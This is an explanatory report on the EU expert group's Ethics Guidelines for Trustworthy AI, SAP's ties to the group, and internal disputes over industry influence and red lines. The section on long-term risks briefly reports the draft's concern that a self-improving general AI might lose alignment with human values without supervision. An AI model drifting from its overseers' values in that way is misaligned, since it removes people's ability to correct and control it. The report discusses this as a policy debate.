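# SAP and the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI: its part in the Trustworthy AI guidelines and their mark on its own rules

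## The expert group, its guidelines and its assessment list

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, appointed the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018 to advise it on AI. The group's best-known product is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of April 2019, a non-binding text on how to build and use AI systems that deserve trust. SAP, a German company that sells software for running businesses, had an executive in the group, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board. SAP also has its own AI rules, some written before the guidelines and some after. SAP could therefore have influenced the guidelines, the guidelines could have influenced SAP's rules, or both. Tracing that influence requires knowing what the group wrote and when.

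### Why the Commission set up the group

The Commission presented an AI strategy in April 2018 with three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. Governments from Denmark to Singapore were already working on ethical principles for AI, as were private initiatives such as the Montreal Declaration. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this abundance helped debate but made it hard for companies to know which rules to follow across the single European market. The Commission wanted one European text that went beyond principles to steps developers could take, so that signing up to voluntary guidelines would not become "an empty PR-exercise".

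This second wish explains who was in the group. The group included philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, as well as trade unions, consumer organisations and companies. The companies were there because they would be expected to apply the result voluntarily. The members came from 28 countries, and 44% were women.

The Commission first asked for two documents: ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and policy recommendations for EU institutions and member states. It allowed six months for a draft of the guidelines and three more for the final text, and people inside and outside the group complained about the timetable. In mid-2019 the Commission extended the mandate by a year, and the group added two more documents. The last came out on 23 July 2020, when DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) announced the end of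 the work. DIGITALEUROPE is the Brussels trade association of the digital technology industry, and its director general was a member of the group.

| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2018 | Draft guidelines, for public comment |
| 8 April 2019 | Final guidelines, with the first assessment list |
| 26 June 2019 | Policy and Investment Recommendations |
| 17 July 2020 | Revised assessment list (ALTAI) |
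| 23 July 2020 | Sectoral Considerations, on the public sector, health care and manufacturing |

Between the draft and the final guidelines, more than 500 people and organisations sent comments, and the group met representatives of the member states. The hardest dispute, according to Smuha, lasted until the final hour of the final meeting and was over whether to list artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can) among the concerns.

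The group adopted the guidelines by consensus. Its rules provided for a vote only if consensus failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but nobody did. Smuha concludes that no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. As the official who had coordinated the work, she was well placed to know, though hardly a neutral judge. Consensus protects better against a faction that wants to force a sentence in than against one that wants a sentence taken out. It also covered the document as a whole, and according to a notice on the first page, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. A member's signature, including SAP's, is therefore poor evidence of what that member thought about any particular line.

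### What the guidelines contain

The guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete, starting with a definition of trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Robust means that it works reliably, both technically and in its social setting, since even well-meant systems can do harm.

The draft had only two components, and the first combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles. Commenters objected that this blurred law and ethics. Some suspected "ethics-washing", the practice of offering ethical principles to keep binding rules away. A small legal task force within the group then separated the lawful component from the ethical one. In the guidelines, the group assumed that everyone obeys the law and gave guidance only on the other two components. It also wrote that it did not mean the guidelines to replace or deter present or future regulation.

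Below the definition, the guidelines set out four principles, which the group drew from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. Respect for human autonomy means that people dealing with an AI system keep control over their own lives, without deception or manipulation. Prevention of harm covers physical and mental harm, with special care for vulnerable people. Fairness covers both outcomes (no unfair bias, a just spread of benefits and costs) and procedure (a way to contest a decision). Explicability means that a system's workings and purpose are open, and that those affected can get an explanation of its decisions as far as possible. The group, which did not vote, also argued over "beneficence", a duty to do good, which is not among the final four. Smuha mentions it as one of the disputes in which the dividing lines often did not match the stakeholder groups,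 so industry members did not always take the same side.

From the four principles the group derived seven requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them, in substance, as follows:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
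3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of its data and access to them.
4. Transparency: the organisation can trace how a result came about and explain it to the person concerned, and people know that they are dealing with an AI system.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system usable for people with disabilities, and involve those it affects.
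6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, on the environment and on future generations.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the results, auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people can obtain redress.

The guidelines distinguish three kinds of human oversight under their first requirement. With a human-in-the-loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. With a human-on-the-loop, people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. A human-in-command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

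A program that ranks job applicants by their CVs shows the difference. A recruiter who checks each ranking before any rejections go out is in the loop. An engineer who set up the program and now monitors its rejection rates is on the loop. A head of personnel who decides not to use the program to choose apprentices is in command. According to the guidelines, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

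The guidelines' seven requirements can conflict with one another, and so can their four principles. The guidelines give the example of predictive policing, which may reduce crime (prevention of harm) but relies on surveillance that limits liberty and privacy (autonomy). Commenters on the draft asked what to do in such cases, and the group added a passage on trade-offs. An organisation should identify the interests and values at stake, acknowledge the conflict openly, and judge each option by the risk it poses to ethical principles and fundamental rights. It should document the reasons for its choice, be accountable for it and keep reviewing it.

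The group held that absolute rights, such as human dignity, are not open to this balancing. It also wrote that where an organisation can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". This is the firmest sentence in the document, but the guidelines are voluntary, so its force depends on the organisation that wants to use the system. A closing section lists "critical concerns", including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons, but the group had given up the idea of red lines, which would have ruled out some uses whatever their benefits.

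### The assessment list

The third chapter of the 2019 guidelines turned the seven requirements into questions for developers and users of AI. The group was uneasy about publishing this chapter. Smuha writes that the group had planned to try the questions on a few real systems first but ran out of time, so it proposed a public trial after publication instead.

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Participants could fill in an online survey, give an in-depth interview or post comments on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. The European Commission's October progress note, *News from the AI HLEG* (2019), records over 100 completed questionnaires and plans for 50 interviews. The Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) puts the final number of participants at over 350.

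Their complaints concerned feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules and best practices. The group responded in the revised list, whose web version is AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It shortened the list, removed overlaps, made the wording consistent, cut adjectives open to interpretation, and let users skip questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations, which commenters had found confused in the draft guidelines a year before. The list is still long, at roughly 80 to 90 questions according to Manganello, Nico and colleagues (2025) in *Testing the applicability of a governance checklist*.

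The CV-ranking program can illustrate a few of them. Its makers should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they begin. The first sample question in AI HLEG's *Fundamental Rights* is whether the system might discriminate against people on grounds such as sex, race, language or religion. The program might do so if the firm used to hire mostly men, because a program trained on those decisions can learn to mark down CVs that look like women's.

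Under the fairness requirement, the makers state whether they have a strategy or procedures against unfair bias in the data and the design of the algorithm. They could answer yes if they compare men's and women's scores every month. Under human oversight, they choose the type that applies, and they might choose human-in-the-loop because a recruiter looks at every ranking, even if only for four seconds. They also state whether the people affected learn that an outcome comes from an algorithm, and a line in the privacy notice might count.

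The answers may all be true, but they don't settle whether the program is fit to use. The list sets no maximum gap between men's and women's scores, no minimum for the recruiter's attention, and no number of bad answers that should stop a launch. The makers rate their own compliance with each requirement, and the web tool turns the ratings into a diagram with some recommendations. AI HLEG's *How to complete ALTAI* states that the diagram is confidential and rests on the organisation's own assessment, and that the expert group does not guarantee that the system meets the requirements. An outsider therefore can't tell how a company's products fared from the fact that it uses the list.

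*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the complaint that the expert group's list provides no criterion for assessment and leaves businesses to judge themselves. According to *E-LENS* (2025), the list also lacks guidance suited to how far an organisation has come in AI ethics. The group left out thresholds because its members, while agreeing on requirements for all AI systems, thought no single way of applying them would suit every context. A limit that makes sense for ranking CVs would be useless for a medical device.

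Still, the lack of thresholds causes problems when developers use the list on their own work. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes a system that estimates age from dental X-rays. Its developers got their lowest score, 3.66, on human agency and oversight, and responded by adding a disclaimer that affirms their respect for human autonomy, which addresses the list more than the underlying problem. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team of business and technical staff found its system weakest on human agency and on societal and environmental well-being, but the web tool produced no recommendations on either. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports a better experience among partners in SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people, who judged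 the tool reliable and easy to use, though ease of use doesn't show that the tool improves systems.

The most informative recent trial of the list comes from a project that builds models to predict the risk and course of Parkinson's disease. In *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, Saad, Dias and colleagues (2026) asked ten of the project's developers and data scientists how important each of the list's 19 sub-topics was to their work. They rated each sub-topic from 1 (low) to 3 (high), or zero if it was irrelevant to the project. The researchers averaged the non-zero ratings and multiplied the average by 10/3, so a sub-topic that everyone rated "low" would score 3.3.

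Accuracy, privacy, reliability and explainability were in the top band, between 7.1 and 8.4. Effects on work and skills scored 4.8, and effects on society and democracy 4.7, which is about 1.4 on the original scale. The environment got zero because the developers, although they worked through all seven requirements, considered it unrelated to the project. The researchers attribute the pattern to pressure on technical teams from deadlines and performance targets. They also call the web tool's scoring opaque and stress that this is a case study of one project, not a validation of the list.

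Manganello and colleagues screened 100 Italian universities, found 13 with a public AI policy, and added one without a policy for comparison. Four coders scored the documents against 27 items adapted from the assessment list to suit AI that grades students, rating each item from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (documented and verifiable implementation). The coders agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Societal well-being had the best coverage, with a normalised average of 52.4, and technical robustness and safety had the worst, with 19.6.

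That is close to the reverse of the Parkinson's developers' priorities. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies measured different things with different instruments and the Italian one tested an adaptation of the list. But it fits what the researchers found in the documents, where aspirations outnumbered working mechanisms. It is also a reason for caution with any organisation's published AI principles, because their wording can closely match the seven requirements while the practice behind it remains unknown.

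### The guidelines and the EU AI Act

The guidelines are still not binding. Binding rules came with the EU AI Act of 2024, which refers to the guidelines in its preamble. In *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, the legislators recall the group's "seven non-binding ethical principles", though the group had called them requirements and kept the word "principles" for the four above them. The legislators want developers to translate the seven into the design and use of AI models "when possible", and want them to serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. They also encourage industry, academia, civil society and standards bodies to take the seven into account in best practices and standards. A recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

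Yet *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the guidelines as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness, and there is a good case for that. The Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include software for sifting job applicants, on human oversight, data governance, transparency, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness, all of which have counterparts among the seven requirements. Smuha reports that the group had already urged the EU, in its June 2019 recommendations, to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives.

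The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was due to apply in full by 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

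## What the official record shows of SAP's part

Markus Noga, SAP's head of machine learning, was a member of the expert group, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board, chaired it. SAP had a third link to the group through its membership of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* charges that SAP was in effect represented three times. But an employee, a board member and a trade association have different obligations to a company, and the evidence on each also differs.

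### Whose seat Markus Noga held

The European Commission opened applications on 9 March 2018 and closed them a month later, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the group's entry in the official register. It planned for up to 30 members and appointed 52. Under the Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members*, individuals could apply in a personal capacity, in which case they had to act independently and in the public interest, or to represent an interest common to many organisations, without speaking for any one of them. An organisation could also apply for its own seat and nominate a representative, whom the Commission could refuse.

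SAP could tell Noga what to argue for if the company held the seat and he was its delegate. A personal appointment would have required him to give the group his independent judgment, though he still went back to his job at SAP afterwards.

It is unclear whether Markus Noga sat on the group in a personal capacity or as SAP's representative. The published list of members describes him as "Senior Vice President of Machine Learning, SAP", but it also gives job titles for solicitors and philosophers, so his title doesn't settle the question. The Commission had committed to listing personal members and organisations separately in the register, but EU Monitor's copy doesn't show member types. In September 2018 SAP announced that the Commission "has appointed Markus Noga", which suggests a personal seat, since otherwise the Commission would have appointed SAP. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), by contrast, called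 itself a member of the group when it commented on the Commission's plans for AI legislation. However, press officers rarely choose their words with the Commission's membership categories in mind.

A later biography also suggests that Noga's appointment was personal. SAPinsider's *Meet the Expert* says he has left SAP for SUSE, another software company, and still lists him as a member of the EU's expert body on AI. If the seat had belonged to SAP, he probably would not have kept it after leaving. But the biography is undated, and the membership it lists may be an old one. The evidence slightly favours a personal appointment, but it is too weak to support any further conclusions.

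A declaration of interests could settle the matter, because the Commission required one only from people who applied in a personal capacity. Thierry Breton said in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) that officials had checked these declarations for conflicts of interest. In March 2026 a researcher, Manon Sebah, asked the Commission for all of the declarations, the list of applicants and the minutes of the selection committee in *AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*. The Commission extended its deadline, missed the new one and then replied with attachments. The website that hosts the correspondence still lists the outcome as unknown.

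Noga would have been a plausible choice under either heading. The Commission wanted all members to have proven experience in AI, and it wanted organisations' representatives to be senior as well. According to Breton, it needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors because the group's two documents also covered research, business and law. When members left, the Commission replaced them from a reserve list, where possible with people of a similar profile.

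### Noga at the meetings

The Commission divided the members into two working groups, one for the guidelines and one for the policy and investment recommendations. Each was to have a chair and a rapporteur to report its results. The groups were to hold their workshops at the same time and place and meet together in plenary sessions. The minutes of the first meeting do not record which group Noga was in. This is a serious gap, because a member assigned to policy would probably have worked on the guidelines mainly in plenary and by commenting on others' drafts.

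That first meeting took place in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The European Commission's *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list 44 of the 52 members as present, including Noga. For the session on ethics, the organisers had assigned every member in advance to one of four breakout groups, each of which picked a moderator and a rapporteur. The members ranked a list of possible themes for the guidelines, suggested missing ones and answered a set of questions, and the rapporteurs then reported to the plenary. They then did the same for policy, in reshuffled groups. So whatever his later assignment, Noga very likely spent part of that day discussing the ethics guidelines with about ten colleagues.

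The minutes summarise the views but name only officials and the chair. Members agreed that the guidelines should not repeat existing law such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. They wanted a text that organisations could put into practice, that supported innovation and that avoided both too much and too little regulation. Some were concerned about particular uses, such as military systems, and wanted limits. One participant asked for a legal framework alongside the ethical one, to protect consumers, and another wanted the AI strategy to concentrate on European competitiveness.

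It would be guesswork to attribute the remark about consumers to Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, or the one about competitiveness to a company such as SAP. Even in the group's main disputes, members' opinions often did not follow their backgrounds.

The group met nine times before it adopted the guidelines. Smuha lists the dates, but her date for the first meeting is a day later than the one in the minutes. The Commission had promised to publish minutes promptly, but those of the other eight meetings are hard to find. According to a short notice from BNVKI, the Benelux association for AI, titled *1st workshop EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, all 52 members and some people from the reserve list attended the second meeting, on 20 September 2018. This may only mean that the group met, since eight members had missed the first meeting. The notice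 mentions only two participants by name, and Noga is not one of them.

The later meetings matter more for the guidelines' wording. The group met on 13 and 14 December 2018, days before it published the draft, and four more times between January and March 2019, when it revised the text. But the firmest evidence that Noga attended is from June 2018, before there was a draft.

### The chairman's two positions

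Ala-Pietilä's tie to SAP is much better documented. His CV on SAP's website, *Dr. h.c. Pekka Ala-Pietilae*, lists him as a member of the supervisory board from 2002 to 2021 and chair of the expert group from 2018 to 2020, so he held both positions for as long as the group existed. In a German company, the supervisory board appoints and oversees the executives but does not run the business. He was therefore responsible for SAP's long-term interests but was not an employee who took instructions from its managers.

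He had been president of Nokia, and while he led the expert group he also chaired the boards of the Finnish companies Sanoma and Huhtamäki. From 2017 to 2019 he chaired Finland's national AI programme. The Commission seems more likely to have picked him because of that work than because of his seat at SAP, though the minutes don't record a reason.

Under the European Commission's call, the Commission's digital department was to appoint the chair from among the members, on the group's recommendation. At the 27 June meeting, Khalil Rouhana, the official who had opened it, announced that Ala-Pietilä was the chair and handed over to him. That item in the minutes contains no mention of a recommendation. Ala-Pietilä then led both the ethics and the policy sessions, and in closing he went through the timetable and told members they had to move quickly.

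A chair has more opportunity to influence a text than an ordinary member, because he runs the debate, can let observers speak and, in a group that works by consensus, has considerable say in when a dispute is over. Ala-Pietilä's remarks about the timetable do not show whether he ever used that position in SAP's favour. If he had applied in a personal capacity, he would have had to declare any circumstances that could create a conflict of interest, so his form would be worth reading too.

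SAP (2024) reported that shareholders re-elected Ala-Pietilä to its supervisory board in May 2024, with 95.5% support, and that he became its chairman. He succeeded Hasso Plattner, one of the company's founders. SAP had first chosen Punit Renjen to succeed Plattner, but it parted with Renjen because they saw the chairman's role differently. It then put Ala-Pietilä forward, and Plattner praised him as "a steadfast ally through many of SAP's pivotal moments" when SAP announced the nomination. The election is good evidence of trust between him and the company, but it came almost four years after the expert group's last document and doesn't show how he chaired the group or that he represented SAP there.

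### DIGITALEUROPE and SAP's direct contacts

Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, has a documented drafting task, but Noga does not. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), published the day the expert group's guidelines came out, introduced her as co-rapporteur for the assessment list. In it, she praised the plan to try the list in practice before finalising it and said companies and governments needed "concrete and pragmatic guidance".

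SAP was a member of DIGITALEUROPE throughout the drafting. It is on the membership list in DIGITALEUROPE (2018), a position paper dated eight days before the draft guidelines, and on the one attached to Bonefeld-Dahl's statement in April 2019. It was one of 66 corporate members, alongside 40 national trade associations. The other companies included Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete with SAP in parts of its business, and Bosch and Nokia, which had their own employees in the expert group. Like every other member, SAP could pass its views to Bonefeld-Dahl.

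In the position paper, which is about software security updates, DIGITALEUROPE opposed fixed deadlines for updates and warned against one-size-fits-all solutions. The assessment list, which DIGITALEUROPE's director general worked on, sets no fixed thresholds either. She may have argued against them, but a philosopher or a hospital engineer could have made the same case, so the resemblance does not by itself show that she influenced the list.

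SAP also met with the Commission directly. LobbyFacts' *SAP*, which republishes data from the EU's lobbying register, lists 44 meetings between the company and commissioners, their staff or heads of department from late 2014 to 2023. None of the meetings held while the group was writing the guidelines had AI as its stated subject. The closest was a meeting about "Digitalisation, data, privacy" with the staff of Andrus Ansip, the commissioner for the digital single market, on 17 January 2019, while the draft was open for comment.

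AI was on the agenda twice in 2020, in February and on 16 July, the day before the group published its revised assessment list. By then the guidelines were more than a year old and the Commission was working on legislation. The data exclude meetings with lower-ranking officials, so SAP may have discussed the guidelines with some of them. But the expert group wrote the text, and SAP had a more direct way to influence it through its executive in the group.

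### What SAP did with the seat in public

SAP announced Noga's appointment in the same September 2018 release as its own AI principles and an external ethics panel, three months before the draft guidelines appeared. SAP wrote that its principles "also contribute to Europe's debate on AI" and immediately afterwards mentioned his place in the expert group. This suggests that SAP hoped its principles would contribute to the European discussion, or at least wanted to be seen as contributing, but it doesn't show that the group took anything from them.

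In June and July 2019, soon after the final guidelines came out, SAP ran a free course about them on openSAP, its online learning platform. According to SAP's description, the course was for anyone who works with or uses AI, and technical knowledge was helpful but not necessary. It began with the opportunities and difficulties of AI, then covered the main concepts, with real examples and the conflicts that could arise in them, and ended with technical and non-technical practical steps.

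Five of the eight teachers were members of the expert group. Besides Noga and Bonefeld-Dahl, they were Leo Kärkkäinen of Nokia, Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Klaus Höckner, a board member of an Austrian association for blind and visually impaired people. Four of the five came from technology companies or their trade association. None of the group's philosophers taught on the course, nor did anyone from a consumer organisation or trade union. Participants rated the course 4.36 stars on average, from 472 votes. SAP retired it in October 2023.

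The other three teachers came from SAP and are more relevant to how the guidelines affected the company. Mathias Cellarius was its data protection officer and Daniel Schmid its chief sustainability officer. Mary Carol Madigan, a machine learning strategist, worked on putting AI ethics into practice at SAP. Within months of publication, people responsible for SAP's own conduct were explaining the guidelines to the public, so they must have known the text well. But teaching the guidelines is easier than changing a product to fit them, and a course description would not normally record product changes.

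These records show that SAP had access to the expert group, that its executive was there at the start, and that the company publicly used the connection to its advantage. Finding out who argued for which sentence would require other documents, such as a written submission from Noga or a draft with his changes marked. The European Commission's call provided for publishing members' submissions along with the minutes, but it allowed exceptions for reasons such as protecting commercial interests and the institution's own decision-making. It also bound the members to professional secrecy.

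## What members said about industry's influence on the text

As soon as the guidelines came out, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who represented Europe's universities in the expert group, and Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC accused industry of weakening them. Both spoke to the journalists Chris Köver and Alexander Fanta, whose article *Keine roten Linien* ("No red lines") appeared in April 2019 on the German news site netzpolitik.org and then in English at AlgorithmWatch. The article covers the arguments inside the group far more fully than the official records do. But Metzinger and Pachl had wanted a stricter text and lost, so their claims about who was to blame need checking against the drafts.

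### The head count

Köver and Fanta count 23 company representatives among the 52 members, or 26 people from industry when they include lobbying associations. They count only four ethics experts and ten organisations for consumer protection and civil rights.

The industry figure may be a little high. The High-Level Expert Group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists 51 members with their affiliations. Seventeen, including the chairman, are listed with companies or investment firms, and five with business associations. That makes 22, or 23 with an independent consultant, so 23 looks more like the total for all of industry than for companies alone. A total of 26 would have to include a few researchers with ties to business. With 22 or 23 members, industry was the largest bloc but did not have a majority.

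Pachl called the group's composition "too industry-dominated" and thought it did not reflect the group's mandate. She also found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection, given how closely AI depends on data. The article's main example is SAP and its three supposed representatives: Noga, the chairman Ala-Pietilä and DIGITALEUROPE.

By the same count, Google, Nokia and Bosch had two representatives each, since each had an employee in the group and belonged to DIGITALEUROPE. SAP differed only in that the group's chairman sat on its supervisory board. The draft's list of members gives his affiliations as AI Finland, Huhtamaki and Sanoma but omits SAP.

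Industry members could not have outvoted everyone else, but under the consensus rule a few determined members could block a sentence, whoever employed them. The number of industry members therefore matters less than which members objected to which passages.

### The red lines

According to Metzinger, he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, had the job of defining red lines, the things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, the automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Bergmann's part in this work suggests that industry members did not all take the same position.

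Metzinger said that industry representatives pushed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Pachl named one of them, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the director general of DIGITALEUROPE, and said she made sure that AI was presented particularly favourably and that "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Instead of red lines, the final text has "concerns" about particular uses and "tensions" between principles, which an organisation should weigh and document.

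Nobody in the article says that Noga, or anyone else at SAP, asked for the deletion. Metzinger did not mention SAP either when he repeated his charge two years later in an interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021). He said that mainly business representatives had stifled more serious ethical approaches early on. SAP belonged to the association that Bonefeld-Dahl led, as did dozens of other companies, but it is unknown what, if anything, SAP asked her to argue for.

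The public draft of 18 December 2018 contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". If the terms were once in the text, someone removed them from an unpublished version before the public consultation. They may have been restored and removed again that winter, but neither witness mentions this. Comparing the two published texts therefore can't show who removed them.

The draft includes all four uses on Metzinger's list under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", but in softened form. On autonomous weapons, the group supported a European Parliament resolution calling for a common legal position, but noted that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, for example by sparing children. On face recognition, it accepted identification where existing law or the protection of core values clearly warranted it, and otherwise wanted developers to assume that people had not consented.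 It was strictest about covert systems, saying that a human "always has to know" whether the other party is a machine.

The draft is inconsistent on scoring. The passage on fundamental rights says citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which is effectively a red line. A few pages later, the draft says only that large-scale scoring by public authorities "endangers" freedom and autonomy, especially when disproportionate or without a legitimate purpose. The group admitted in the draft that it had not agreed on how far these uses raised concerns, and asked the public for help.

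Metzinger complained that the final text had no non-negotiable principles left. That isn't quite right, because, as Smuha points out, the group exempted absolute rights, such as human dignity, from any trade-off in the final version. In the December draft it had said only that there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs", so the text became stricter on this point after the consultation.

Still, an absolute right is a poor substitute for the red lines Metzinger lost, which are the easiest kind of rule to check from outside. A ban on scoring citizens, for example, names a specific use, so an outsider can see whether someone has broken it. A rule that dignity is absolute leaves each organisation to decide whether its own system violates dignity, and few will conclude that it does.

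### The long-term risks

The dispute over long-term risks is easier to trace because the public draft had a sub-section on them. The group conceded there that all existing AI was limited to particular domains and that such scenarios might be very improbable, but argued that they could cause very great harm. Its three examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that make moral judgments by themselves and act on them) and an artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision.

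The group gave its reasons in footnotes. Conscious machines might suffer, possibly on a large scale. Artificial moral agents might make it harder to hold humans responsible. A system that keeps building more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers were careful. The group wanted Europe to invest in reducing the uncertainty about such risks, but warned that the sub-section was "highly controversial" among its members.

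According to Köver and Fanta, only a footnote remained in April, recording that some members saw strong AI, artificial consciousness and the like as possible examples of "such long-term risks" while many others considered this unrealistic. The word "such" suggests that the main text still mentioned long-term risks in general, and that the group had moved the examples to the footnote and dropped the arguments for them. This fits Smuha's account that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but fought over whether general intelligence and moral agents belonged among them.

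In this case, the pressure came from academics. Köver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. They add that Floridi had recently wanted to advise Google on its ethics board, which hints at an industry connection. But the public comments on the draft split the same way as the group did, so people could hold this view without Google's influence. A head count also explains little here, since two of the 52 members may have been enough to decide the outcome.

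The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was not in the group, recalls in a 2019 blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, that he helped Metzinger prepare some passages towards the end of the group's work, without success.

### Other changes between the draft and the final text

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components of trustworthy AI | Two | Three, with law separate from ethics |
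| Ethical principles | Five, including beneficence | Four, without beneficence |
| Requirements | Ten | Seven |
| Conflicts between principles | No set way to resolve them | A procedure for trade-offs; some rights absolute |
| Long-term risks | Sub-section with three examples | Examples in a footnote |
| Case studies | Four, promised for the final text | Left out for lack of time, according to Smuha |

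The revision favoured business less consistently than one would expect if industry had controlled it. The group dropped the principle of beneficence, under which the draft had mentioned "prosperity, value creation and wealth maximization". It also made societal and environmental well-being, which was not among the draft's ten requirements, one of the final seven. Companies may not have minded, since a voluntary requirement to consider the environment costs them little.

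The case studies would have applied the assessment list to medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling by law enforcement. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Metzinger counts case studies, long-term risks and concrete applications as substance that had been "destroyed". Smuha's explanation, the tight timetable, is more convincing for the case studies.

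### "Ethics washing" and the replies

Metzinger's broader accusation was "ethics washing", which some commenters had already suspected in the draft. He aimed it mainly at companies but thought that politicians, too, sometimes used ethics as a substitute for regulation. Köver and Fanta's examples are an institute for AI ethics in Munich that Facebook financed and the guidelines that companies "from Google to SAP" were imposing on themselves. This is their article's only criticism of SAP's own actions, and it concerns the company's principles rather than its part in the expert group. They offer no evidence about SAP's motives.

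In an opinion piece for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy, and that it served to decorate an investment strategy. But he also described the guidelines as the best in the world on the subject, said that the United States and China had nothing comparable, and considered their grounding in European fundamental rights excellent.

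He wanted to move the debate from industry to the universities. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*, he wanted the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics. He later said he had pressed for a chair in AI ethics at every European university. Both proposals are defensible, but his own profession stood to gain from them, much as companies did from vague rules.

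By 2021 he was more bitter, telling Forschung & Lehre that large European companies weren't serious about ethics, wanted only voluntary commitments and openly threatened to leave Europe if anyone regulated them. He granted that they had one good argument, that high standards could drive investors and good researchers to countries with low ones.

Floridi replied most directly to the critics in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, a May 2019 comment that cites Metzinger's piece. He disclosed that he belonged to the expert group and that Google had funded some of his research. He argued that ethics still has a role where good laws exist, because there can be ethical reasons not to do something legal, such as leaving a medical decision entirely to an algorithm.

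Floridi also conceded that the guidelines were not very original, but saw an advantage in that. With more than 70 sets of AI principles in circulation, a company could choose the one that best justified what it was already doing. A single authoritative European text would make this harder. This is a good argument for a common standard, and it applies to companies such as SAP that had written their own principles. But it does not answer Metzinger's complaint about the drafting, since a common standard can still be too weak, and Floridi does not discuss the red lines.

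Smuha defends the group on different grounds. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so she thinks critics who disliked this should have complained to the Commission. She adds that many EU laws already applied to AI and that nobody had declared a pause on new ones. She also says that members' views often did not follow their backgrounds. This was true of their views on long-term risks, which she mentions, but she does not include the red lines among her examples.

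Köver and Fanta report that in November 2018 the group broke off its discussion of laws, fearing that it would not finish the guidelines in time. They thought this suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter rules. The direct delay was short, however, as the draft had announced the policy recommendations for May 2019 and they appeared on 26 June. In them, the group called on the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns", the same uses that Metzinger had wanted to rule out, so if industry hoped to use the group to prevent legislation, it did not succeed there.

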